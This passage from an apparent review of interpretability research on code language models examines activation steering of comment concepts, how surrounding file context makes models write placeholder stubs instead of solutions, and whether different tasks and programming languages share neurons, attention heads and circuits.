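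The 90 per cent loss comes from the reasoning model in the refinement task, on the 17 snippets with multiline comments. Suppressing the multiline concept lowered BLEU from 70.57 to 6.90. But trimmed BLEU, which the researchers calculated after removing irrelevant text around the answer, rose from 72.44 to 82.23. The number of exact matches did not change.

The most likely explanation is that the steered model wrote a similar revision and surrounded it with other text. Extra text lowers BLEU because a smaller share of the output matches the reference. For example, if an 840-word answer contains a perfect copy of a 60-word reference revision and nothing else in it matches, about 7 per cent of its words and word sequences match the reference, and the BLEU score is about 7.

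The apparent harm to refinement largely disappears on trimmed BLEU. Suppression raised the score in six of nine comparisons, five times by less than 1.3 points, and lowered it in the other three, all in the generic model. Whether suppressing comments hurts refinement therefore depends mainly on whether surrounding text counts against the answer. That text could matter in practice, since a tool that pastes the whole output into a file would break the program. But this is a formatting problem, and is only weak evidence of how the model uses comments to revise code.

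### Does steering work like adding or deleting comments?

If suppressing the concept makes a model process commented code as if it had no comments, it should have roughly the same effect as deleting the comments. The table allows a rough check. In completion, both changes lowered the number of correct identifier lists in all three models, and each lowered it from 91 to 87 in the code model. The effects were less similar in translation, where the code model did slightly worse when the comments were deleted and slightly better when the concept was suppressed, although both differences are too small to rule out chance.

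Activation should then undo the effect of deleting the comments, but in completion it did not. The code model's score fell from 87 to 81 instead of rising back towards 91. The generic model also got worse, and the reasoning model stayed at 66.

Some results suggest that disturbing a concept matters more than whether it is suppressed or activated. In the generic model, translation improved from 17 to 21 programs when the researchers suppressed the comment concept and from 18 to 22 when they activated it. Both interventions also helped for each of the three comment types. If the comment concept interfered with translation, activating it should have made translation worse. In refinement, the reasoning model's BLEU score fell to between 6.9 and 8.4 for every concept, whether the researchers suppressed or activated it.

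A random baseline, which moves the states by the same distance at the same layers but in a random direction, could test this explanation. Imani and colleagues considered one but left it out because two earlier studies had shown that guided steering reliably moves models towards or away from concepts such as safety. However, one of the works they cite does make this comparison. In a workshop version of *Do LLMs Internally "know" When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo et al. (2024) report that their steering improved instruction-following compared with random changes. Success with another concept also can't show how much a random change would affect a translation or a BLEU score.

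Ordinary variation between runs is another possible cause. The researchers ran each condition once. Their description of the set-up gives the reasoning model's temperature as 0.6, which would make its choice of tokens partly random, but they later say that every model ran at temperature 0. If 0.6 is right, a second run without steering could also have changed a few of the reasoning model's 43 translations.

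A CAV may also be a poor direction for steering even when the model uses the concept. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026), steering towards secure code with a probe's weight vector consistently worked less well than steering with the difference between average states. A weak effect from a comment CAV would therefore not show that a model ignores comments.

### The task and the code changed together

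The three benchmarks use different code, and their comments may differ in length, quality and usefulness. Imani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not attribute the different steering effects to the task alone, so they then compared ten tasks on the same code. But they did not steer the models in that comparison.

The experiments did not steer summarisation, so nobody has tested whether summaries get worse when a comment concept is suppressed. Summarisation's high scores for specific comment types therefore can't be tied to any function. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. The generic model's Javadoc score was lower for translation than for any other task, yet suppressing Javadocs in that model during translation produced the 67 per cent gain, although the gain amounted to only a small number of programs.

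A better test would steer the model on the same snippets under several task instructions, with a random direction as a control. For the faulty function `largest`, researchers could suppress the comment concept and check whether the summary still mentions the largest value in the array and whether the repair still replaces `0` with `values[0]`. Suppression might harm the repair more, because the repair depends more on what the comment says, even though repair mostly scored lower than summarisation for the specific comment types.

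### Steering for types and programming languages

Most other steering studies of code obtain a vector and apply it within one task. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha studied only type prediction, in which a model fills in a missing type annotation. Their test sets contained, for each model, 100 programs that it got wrong after they had renamed variables or types or removed other annotations. Steering five neighbouring layers corrected 50 to 60 per cent of the TypeScript programs when they had used every kind of edit, and up to 80 per cent when they had only renamed types.

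The researchers selected programs on which the models' accuracy was zero without steering. Any disturbance could only raise accuracy, so a random baseline was essential, and random vectors performed poorly. Steering also nearly always did better than putting two worked examples in the prompt. Vectors from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python as vectors from Python itself, which is good evidence that the models share a way of predicting types across the two languages. This result is not evidence about other tasks, such as repairing a type error.

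Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, studied transfer between languages in more detail. They modelled the internal state Z for a programming request as a sum of separate parts:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

Strategy here means whether the program uses iteration or recursion. If the parts add up like this, the difference between the states for two functions should be the same in every language. The researchers calculated this difference from other languages, added it to the state for a new language, and blocked the model from attending to the original description. In three current transformer-based models and one recurrent model, the resulting programs usually computed the new function and passed its tests. Changing function, language and strategy at once was much harder.

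The same design could be used to compare tasks. Researchers would measure how a comment or a bug changes the model's state under a summary instruction, then add that change to the state under a repair instruction. If the comment's effect didn't depend on the task, it should carry over to repair. Christensen and colleagues' results don't settle this, because all their models were generating code.

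### Steering for security across tasks

Two studies of code security did take vectors from one kind of task and apply them to another. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, derived theirs from a multiple-choice prompt that showed a secure and an insecure version of some Python code, labelled (A) and (B), and asked the model to choose. They appended each answer in turn and subtracted the model's average internal state after the insecure choice from its average after the secure one. They then added the resulting vector at one layer while the model completed unfinished programs.

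In all six models, steering raised the share of completions that both worked and passed the security checks. The gain ranged from 0.9 percentage points in StarCoder2, which is within the margin of error, to 7.5 in DeepSeek-Coder, where the share rose from 52.8 to 60.3 per cent. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it lowered the share in four of the six models, which is some evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

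The same vector affected the two tasks differently. When Llama 3.1 chose between snippets, subtracting the vector changed more answers than adding it did, which suggested that the model was easier to make less secure than more secure. In completion, subtracting it had almost no effect on the share of programs that both worked and were secure, which was 50.6 per cent with steering and 49.7 per cent without. The contrast may not come from the way the model represents security, because the code also differed and a single letter is much easier to change than a whole program. Still, it shows that researchers can't predict a vector's effect on one task from its effect on another.

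Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, took their vectors from finished code. They trained a probe and calculated a correction for each of nine kinds of vulnerability. While the model wrote new code, they applied a correction only when the matching probe detected a risk, and they weakened the corrections as the answer grew longer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, corrections along the probes' own directions raised the share of secure programs from 76.8 to 84.3 per cent. In the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions, the same method lowered it slightly.

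The 7-billion-parameter model also became more secure when the researchers reversed the corrections to make it less secure, scoring 80.4 per cent compared with 76.8 without steering. Yu and colleagues suggest that the corrections for different vulnerabilities may have partly cancelled out because they were all added at once. The increase could also be a general effect of disturbing the model, as in the generic model's translations.

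| Study | Where the vector came from | Task steered | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imani and colleagues | Java files with and without comments, no instruction | Translation, completion, refinement | Unsteered model |
| Lucchetti and Guha | Type prediction | Type prediction | Random vector, worked examples |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Choice between two snippets | Completion | Unsteered model, other security methods |
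| Yu and colleagues | Finished secure and vulnerable code | Code generation | Unsteered model, a trained prefix called SVEN |

The strength of the steering may explain part of the damage in the comment experiments. Wendlinger and colleagues changed one layer and Lucchetti and Guha usually five, whereas Imani and colleagues changed up to 64 and pushed the score to an extreme at each. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that stronger steering can degrade the output even when it only targets the choice of programming language or library. When Yu and colleagues kept their corrections at the same strength throughout an answer instead of weakening them, security rose slightly, from 84.3 to 85.8 per cent, but the share of correct solutions on a standard programming test fell from 82.0 to 69.6 per cent. A fair comparison between tasks would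 therefore test several strengths on each, since a strength that does little harm on one task may ruin the answers on another.

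## Can the surrounding file change which task the model performs?

The surrounding file can determine whether a model completing code writes a function or leaves it blank for someone else to fill in, even though no instruction mentions either task. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect in 24 open models and traced it inside three small ones. The effect disappeared when instruction-tuned models answered freely in a chat format, so a finding about completion may not hold for chat.

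Here is a Python version of `largest` without its body:

```python
# hw3/starter.py

def largest(values):
    """Return the largest value in the list."""
```

In a file of finished solutions, the next line is working code, but in a student exercise it may be `# Your code here` or `pass`, a statement that does nothing. The path in the first line suggests an exercise, and changing `starter` to `solution` would suggest a finished solution. A completion prompt has no task instruction to specify which kind of line to write. Fill-in-the-middle training doesn't help much either, because it has no built-in way to separate background code from what the developer explicitly wants (*Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, 2025).

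### One function or one line above the task

Zhang and colleagues used the 164 problems of HumanEval, a Python benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem supplies a function's signature and a docstring that describes it, and the model writes the body. They placed a cue above each problem, either a neighbouring function or a header of one or two lines. The neighbouring function's body was finished, missing or a stub such as `pass`. The header made the file look like an exercise, a set of reference solutions or neither.

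A model counted as deferring if the first line it wrote was a placeholder comment, `pass`, `...` or `raise NotImplementedError`. The table gives the median deferral rate over 23 models, leaving out three that skipped the body for a technical reason.

| Text above the problem | Deferral rate |
|---|---|
| Finished neighbour | 3.0% |
| Neighbour containing `# Your code here` and `pass` | 98.4% |
| Neighbour without a body | 30.7% |
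| Neutral header | 16.8% |
| Reference header | 18.2% |
| Exercise header | 61.8% |

The median within-model difference was 95.7 percentage points between a stubbed and a finished neighbour, and 37.6 between exercise and reference headers. Seed-Coder-8B deferred on 98.2 per cent of problems after a stubbed neighbour and on none without a cue.

The neighbour result is weaker evidence of an implicit task than its size suggests, because the models mostly copied the neighbour's stub, such as `raise NotImplementedError` or `...`. For every kind of stub, the median model repeated the neighbour's first line on 93 to 98 per cent of problems and used a different form of deferral on at most 0.2 per cent. If a model had been treating the file as an exercise, it should sometimes have written the form of deferral it usually produces instead of the neighbour's.

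A header gives the model nothing to copy, but some of the exercise headers contained instructions, such as "fill in the functions". Zhang and colleagues therefore tested pairs of paths without any verb. Changing one word, as from `starter.py` to `solution.py`, raised or lowered deferral by a median of 16.6 points. Changing only the folder containing `utils.py`, from a course to a project, had an effect of 16.9 points. Both effects were significant in all 23 models. This is good evidence that the models respond to the kind of file and not just to instructions inside it.

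Deferring can make a model fail problems that it could solve. When the researchers blocked placeholder comments in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, it solved 14 problems it had failed before and failed two it had solved, raising its score from 42.7 to 50.0 per cent. Most other models gained little. Difficulty may also play some part, since the Qwen model had deferred at least half the time on 59 problems and solved only 10 of them when they appeared below a finished neighbour.

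### Do real files work the same way?

In a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub, unfinished functions tend to occur in the same files. A function with a docstring is unfinished 12.6 per cent of the time if its file contains another unfinished function, and 0.4 per cent otherwise. A model that leaves a function unfinished after a stub is therefore making a reasonable prediction.

Zhang and colleagues gave the models the original text that came before each of 2,860 functions, half of which had an unfinished function above them. In that half, the median model deferred or left the body empty 34.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for the original programmers. The close match may be partly due to memorisation, because many of these files were probably in the training data and 40.6 per cent of the models' first lines were identical to the originals.

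The cue also caused mistakes. Where the programmer had written real code, an unfinished function above it raised the rate of false deferrals from 0.5 to 7.1 per cent. When the unfinished function was further down the file and outside the prompt, the rate was only 0.9 per cent. Both groups of files contain unfinished functions, so the increase must come mainly from the text in the prompt and not from the kind of file that contains them.

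The sampled training data doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote a placeholder comment on 34.8 per cent of HumanEval problems without any cue. None of the 23,617 documented functions in the sample began with such a comment. The comments may come from course templates, which are probably underrepresented in the sample because it excludes near-duplicate files.

### Reading the choice layer by layer

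To see when a model chooses between a comment and code, the researchers used the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally converts only its last hidden state into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

logits(l) = W · norm(h(l))

where h(l) is the state after layer l, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Turning the scores into probabilities shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training.

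Zhang and colleagues applied this method at the start of the function body, on problems where the model went on to write a placeholder. At layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, tokens that open a comment had a total probability of 0.03, compared with 0.54 for tokens that begin an implementation. The two probabilities were equal at layer 20, and the probability of comment tokens then peaked at 0.77. It also rose late in three other models.

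This does not prove that the model made the choice late, because a state can carry information that the output matrix cannot yet turn into the right token. In *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from the previous sentence, and the word appeared in the lens only in the last few layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a larger gap with function vectors, the task vectors described earlier. These vectors steered models best at layers 2 to 8, but the answers appeared in the lens only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the correct answer did not appear in the lens at any layer.

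A linear probe also separated states that preceded a comment from states that preceded code, with an AUC of about 0.99 in late layers. This is unsurprising, since the model is about to produce different tokens in the two cases. Imani and colleagues' comment probes instead detected comments already in the input.

### Where each cue reaches the choice

Activation patching gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's output. The researchers ran each problem with a cue for a solution and again with a cue for a skeleton. They then copied a layer's output from the solution run into the skeleton run, at the last prompt position and the positions after it. Their measure M was the log-odds of the correct first line of code over `# Your code here`. The effect of a patch is

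(M patched − M skeleton) / (M solution − M skeleton)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch closed the whole gap. For the neighbour cue in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the gap was 7.83, which multiplies the odds by about 2,500. The table gives the layer at which patching closed half of the gap, then 90 per cent of it.

| Model | Layers | Header | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 28 | 15, 17 | 19, 23 |
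| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | 17, 19 | 18, 22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24 | 12, 21 | 13, 22 |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost all of the header's effect was in place by layer 17, but the lens readings still favoured code at layer 18. This suggests that the information arrives before the late rise in comment tokens makes the choice visible. The comparison is rough because the lens readings come from prompts without a header.

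Patching shows where information is but not how it got there, so Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to each cue in one half of the network at a time. Blocking it in the first half removed 77 to 87 per cent of the header's effect. Blocking it in the second half removed 92 and 83 per cent of the neighbour's effect in the two Qwen models, but only 55 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder, where the first half also mattered. For the header, the researchers blocked attention from every later position, including the signature and docstring, but for the neighbour they blocked it only from the positions where the model makes its choice.

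The header test is relevant to whether context changes how a model encodes the code itself. The header comes before the signature and docstring, so it can alter their states. But blocking all positions together can't show whether the header works by altering those states or by influencing the final position directly.

A probe may also detect an implicit task in token states that have little influence on the model's output. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models worked examples from which to infer a task. A probe could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt. But patching a token's state into a prompt without examples reliably made the model perform the task only when the state came from certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before the answer. Detecting "exercise" in a docstring's state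 with a probe would therefore not show that this state causes the deferral.

### Copying heads and steering

To find out how the models copy a stub, the researchers disabled the 16 heads that attended most strongly from the point of choice to the neighbour's body. This removed 58 per cent of the neighbour's effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 39 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version and 28 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder. Disabling random sets of 16 heads from the same layers removed at most 4 per cent. Three other heads, which raise the scores of comment tokens, passed on 33 to 40 per cent of what the original 16 contributed.

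Most of the important heads were not induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Of the 12 heads with the largest individual effects in each model, only one or two passed a test for this behaviour. The copying is also spread across many heads, since intervening on only the strongest 8 of the 16 heads removed no more than 26 per cent of the effect.

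The steering results are convincing in only one of the two models tested against a random control. The researchers took the average difference between states before comments and states before code, and added it where the model was about to write code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this changed the choice on 68 of 131 problems, while a random direction of the same size changed it on 4. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it changed the choice on 26 of 98 problems, but a random direction changed it on 20.

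The direction also seems to be more about writing comments than about deferring the code. In Qwen3-8B-Instruct, adding the direction produced 29 explanatory comments and only 4 placeholders, and the model solved as many problems as before. A model can write a comment and still complete the function, so part of the internal evidence is about the form of the next line rather than the task.

Steering along a placeholder direction more than closed the header gap in all three models, but closed at most 23 per cent of the neighbour gap. An intervention that works on one cue can therefore fail on another, even when both cues lead the model to write the same line.

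### From completion to chat

In the tests so far, the model continued a file. Zhang and colleagues also tried three instruction-tuned models with a chat template. In one version, the answer began with the code prompt, so the model still had to continue it. In the other, the model wrote the whole answer itself.

| Model | Header effect, completion | Header effect, chat with code already begun | Deferral after a stub, chat with code already begun |
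|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 31.1 points | 2.1 points | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 29.5 points | 0.1 points | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 59.5 points | 0.0 points | 4.3% |

No model deferred when it answered freely, even after a stubbed neighbour. In 91 to 99 per cent of the free answers that followed a stubbed neighbour, the model also wrote the neighbour's missing body. The weights are the same across each row, so the change must come from the prompt format.

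The effect also appeared in fill-in-the-middle prompts, so it doesn't depend on strict left-to-right completion. A stubbed function below the gap raised deferral in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 8.5 to about 98 per cent.

It is still unclear what the chat format changes inside the model, because the internal experiments used only completion prompts, mostly on base models. In a chat, the cue might be missing from the hidden states, or it might be present without affecting the answer. Zhang and colleagues have a linear classifier that recognises skeleton files from the last-token state with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.999. Retraining and testing it on chat prompts would show whether the hidden states still contain the cue.

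In another setting, steering could reproduce a chat template's effect. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight instruction-tuned models about themselves. The models added disclaimers, such as saying they were just an AI, in 53 per cent of answers with the template and 36 per cent without it. In three of the models, adding a "disclaimer" direction without the template raised the rate to roughly the level seen with the template or higher. A similar experiment could test whether a chat template suppresses deferral by moving the model's state along one direction.

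Comparing a base model in completion with an instruction-tuned model in chat would mix the effect of the format with the effect of the training. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that training alone can make a large difference. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored higher than the base version at completing functions from a docstring (59.9 against 54.6 per cent), but lower at filling gaps in existing code (57.4 against 69.7 per cent).

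### When an instruction contradicts the file

Zhang and colleagues changed the context, not an explicit task instruction, so their results don't show how a model would represent the same file under "Summarise" and "Fix the bug". In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction against the context, but measured only the output of two commercial coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They removed faulty code from 1,000 Python files, put it back nearby as a comment, and asked the tools to fill the gap. They then repeated the test with the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code." The table shows the number of faulty completions when the comment was one line below the gap.

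| Tool and model | No faulty comment | Faulty comment | Faulty comment and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 |

Huang and colleagues report that the instruction reduced defects by only 5 to 22 per cent, but the total includes many defects that would have occurred without the comment. The instruction removed 55 per cent of the extra defects that came with the comment in Copilot with GPT-4o, and 29 and 23 per cent in the two tools with Claude. In Cursor with GPT-4o, defects fell below the level without the comment. Huang and colleagues did not test the instruction on files without the comment, so some of the improvement may come from adding an instruction at all. Because both tools are closed, the researchers could not check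 whether the instruction changed how the models represented the faulty comment or only what they wrote.

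## Do different tasks use the same neurons and attention heads?

Different tasks tend to depend on the same large components, such as whole MLP blocks, but on different individual neurons. The evidence comes from studies of short-answer questions, natural-language tasks and differences between programming languages. No study appears to have compared the components a model uses to summarise, complete and repair the same code.

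### How much overlap would chance produce?

Researchers usually pick out the units that matter most for each task and count how many the tasks have in common. For two sets A and B, they report one of two measures:

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

shared fraction = |A ∩ B| / size of the smaller set

Suppose each set is a random share p of all the units. Then a fraction p² of the units falls in both sets and 2p − p² in at least one, so the expected Jaccard index is p / (2 − p). The expected shared fraction is p.

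| Share of units in each set | Jaccard index by chance | Shared fraction by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |

These levels cast doubt on what looks like the clearest evidence for separate neurons. *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets small devices run language models by loading only some of the MLP neurons. The researchers recorded which neurons were most active in Llama 3.2 3B while it answered questions, summarised news and translated German, and kept the top 40 per cent in each layer. Sets from different batches of prompts for the same task overlapped by 58.6 to 69.5 per cent, while sets for different tasks overlapped by only 24 to 26 per cent. They concluded that each task has its own specialised neurons.

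The paper doesn't define overlap in its main text. If it used the Jaccard index, 24 to 26 per cent is what two random sets would give. If it used the shared fraction, the overlap is far below the 40 per cent expected by chance. Neither reading fits another of the paper's results, in which the top 40 per cent of neurons for any two tasks overlapped by 68 to 72 per cent and about 60 per cent were common to all three.

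The low figure may describe only the neurons outside the core that all three tasks share, which would reconcile the figures, although the paper doesn't say so. Suppose that two tasks share 70 per cent of their top neurons, including the 60 per cent common to all three. Removing that core leaves 40 per cent of each set, and the two tasks share 10 of those 40 points, or 25 per cent.

If that is right, two tasks share about as many top neurons as two batches of prompts for a single task. But the comparison is uneven, because the 68 to 72 per cent overlap between tasks came from 100 prompts per task and the within-task figures came from batches of ten. More prompts give a steadier ranking, which raises the overlap. The tasks also used different texts, so German words or news vocabulary could account for some of the neurons that differed.

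Kabakibo and colleagues also tested whether the choice of neurons affects the output. In one setup, the model always used the 30 per cent of neurons most active in translation, plus another 10 per cent selected for each prompt. It translated German far better this way than when all its neurons were selected from the prompt (BLEU scores of 25.68 and 1.70). But they didn't try translating with the neurons chosen for summarisation, so the gain may come from having any stable set of neurons, not from having the right one for the task.

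### Removing the components a task depends on

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) did make the swap. They studied circuits, small sets of components that together cause a behaviour, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, reading an object's colour from a passage, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

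To find a circuit, they paired each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as another sum. They then estimated how much each component's output contributes to the right answer:

score = (a′ − a) · g

where a and a′ are the component's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and g is the average gradient of the right answer's log-probability along a path between the two. This approximates activation patching without a separate run for every component. They kept the top 10 per cent of components for each prompt. A task's circuit was then every component that made this cut on at least half of 1,000 prompts.

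Finally, they set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on new prompts. The specificity gap is how much accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when each of the other five circuits is removed. If each task used separate components, the gap would be large.

| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | Jaccard index between tasks | Specificity gap |
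|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.56 on average | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | at most 0.19, except for the two science tasks | 29.4 points |

When circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing the addition circuit lowered performance on a science question about as much as removing the science circuit did. When circuits were made up of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance much more than removing another task's circuit. The exception was the task of identifying who receives the object, where removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

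The high overlap between the larger circuits partly reflects how few MLP blocks there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and its circuits contained about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 drawn from 26 blocks share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least about 0.85. High overlap in this model therefore mostly shows that MLP blocks matter across tasks.

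Llama-3.2-3B is a better test because it has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Its six circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). If the blocks and heads in each circuit had been chosen independently at random, with circuit sizes unchanged, all six would have shared about three blocks and no heads. The common core is therefore not due to chance, at least with this method of finding circuits.

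One of the three heads seems to do little with the prompt, since it directs 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another, in layer 15, directs 74 per cent to the body of the prompt. This head fetches different information depending on the task, with 34 per cent of its attention going to the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent to the names in sentences about two people.

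The neurons are not entirely separate either. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit had about 850 neurons and shared an average of 25 with another task's circuit. That overlap is small, but random circuits of the same sizes would share only about nine neurons. Some of the excess may arise because important neurons cluster in certain layers.

The two science tasks, which have similar questions and the same multiple-choice format, were the only pair with substantial neuron overlap, at 0.35 to 0.56. The colour task is also multiple-choice, but its passages are about coloured objects, and its neurons hardly overlapped with those for the science tasks. Much of the apparent separation between tasks may therefore come from the prompts' subject matter. The neuron circuits for summarising and repairing the same Java function might overlap far more than those for addition and science.

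The circuits found also depend heavily on the method used to score components. Li and Subramani repeated the study with relevance patching, which computes the gradient differently. The specificity gap was still small for heads and blocks (5.4 points) and large for neurons (26.8). But for the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and blocks with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between different tasks under one method. If one study examined summarisation and another examined repair with a different method, they could therefore find different circuits even if the model used the same one for both tasks.

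All six tasks have very short answers. Writing a summary or a corrected function takes many tokens, and the important components may change during generation.

### When the format changes but the task doesn't

A summary is in English and a repair is in Java, so the two tasks also differ in the form of the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) measured how much form alone can matter. They presented each of seven relations between words, such as antonyms, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

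Function vectors, which sum the outputs of the heads that most affect the answer, depended heavily on the question format. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. A researcher who compared antonyms in one format with synonyms in another would have mistaken what was mostly a difference in format for a difference between tasks.

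The researchers then chose heads in another way. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of 1,050 prompts, and checked whether the similarity was higher when both prompts involved the same relation, whatever their format. They added up the outputs of the heads that did best on this test to get a concept vector (unrelated to the CAVs used for comments). Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although format still had some influence.

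The two kinds of vector also had different effects on Llama 3.1 70B. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of antonyms and of translation into French, and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation. The table shows the token whose probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
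|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions pushed the model to begin its answer with an option such as "(a)", while the concept vectors consistently made the English antonym more likely. But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt gave no examples of the relation. Unlike function vectors, they seem able to strengthen a task that is already present but not to start one.

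The two methods selected mostly different heads, though their lists overlapped more than chance would predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-20 lists shared one head, and the two top-100 lists shared 28. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about ten.

Summarisation and repair could therefore look more separate in a search for the heads that most affect the output than in a search for heads that carry the same information about the function in both tasks. Both results could be correct. To learn whether a bug detector built for code review will work during repair, a researcher needs the second kind of search, and then a test of whether the model uses that information.

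### Do programming languages share neurons?

Most studies of shared neurons in code models compare programming languages rather than tasks. They are indirect evidence about tasks, because a model that uses the same neurons for Java and Python might also use the same neurons for summarising and repairing Java.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to English or to one of 11 programming languages. They measured the probability p(z) that a neuron is active on text in language z, divided by the total over all the languages to get q(z), and calculated the entropy

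H = −Σ q(z) ln q(z), with the sum over languages z

A low entropy means the neuron responds mainly to one or two languages. With only two languages, a neuron active 60 per cent of the time on both has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it is active 60 per cent of the time on Java and 5 per cent on Python, the entropy is about 0.27. The same calculation would work for tasks if each language were replaced with an instruction and the code stayed the same.

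To check the labels, Kargaran and colleagues switched off each language's neurons and measured how much worse the model predicted text in every language. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a language's neurons affected that language most in the majority of cases, but removing the neurons for Java or C# affected other languages nearly as much. In CodeLlama 7B, only English had clearly specific neurons. They suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share neurons because its later training was mostly on code.

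Neurons exclusive to a single programming language were mainly in the top three layers of both models, where each model selects its next token. If the same pattern holds for tasks, many of the neurons that differ between summarisation and repair may also be in those layers, and may have more to do with writing English or Java than with understanding the function.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) applied the same entropy method to Llama 3.1 8B but got a different result when it tested whether the model could still write working programs. Removing the neurons labelled as JavaScript-specific raised the success rate in JavaScript from 40.9 to 47.1 per cent. Removing the Python neurons lowered the JavaScript rate to 26.0 per cent, a larger loss than it caused in Python. Yin and colleagues removed between 1,260 and 2,752 neurons per language, while Kargaran's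 team had found selective effects with about 400 and a different measure of harm. Whether a neuron earns a label such as "Java neuron" appears to depend on how many neurons researchers remove and which task they then test.

Yin and colleagues got better results with a score that multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's prediction error, so a neuron scores highly only if it is active and affects the output. Removing the neurons chosen this way sharply reduced performance in the intended language and had little effect on other languages. These neurons made up less than 0.7 per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

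When the researchers removed the 14,304 neurons they had labelled language-agnostic using the entropy method, about 1 per cent of the total, Llama 3.1 8B failed every problem in all five languages. This is strong evidence that the model depends on a small set of neurons shared across languages, but weaker evidence that the set is specific to programming. The set was at least five times as large as any single language's, the researchers did not test the removal of a random set of equal size, and the model may need the same neurons to write anything.

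### What "task" means in a study of Python and Rust

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) does not compare summarisation with repair, although its subtitle refers to separating the roles of task, language and model. It tests two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, only as they process code to predict the next token. Wilam calls a property "task-determined" if it is the same in both models, assuming that it comes from their shared task of predicting code. Because the task never varies, the study cannot show whether a property differs between summarisation and repair.

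Wilam measured 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, such as `import` and `for`. For each, the study identified the MLP outputs that were strongly active whenever the construct was actually used, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared in a string or comment. The remaining fraction measures how much of the activity belongs to the construct and not just to the word.

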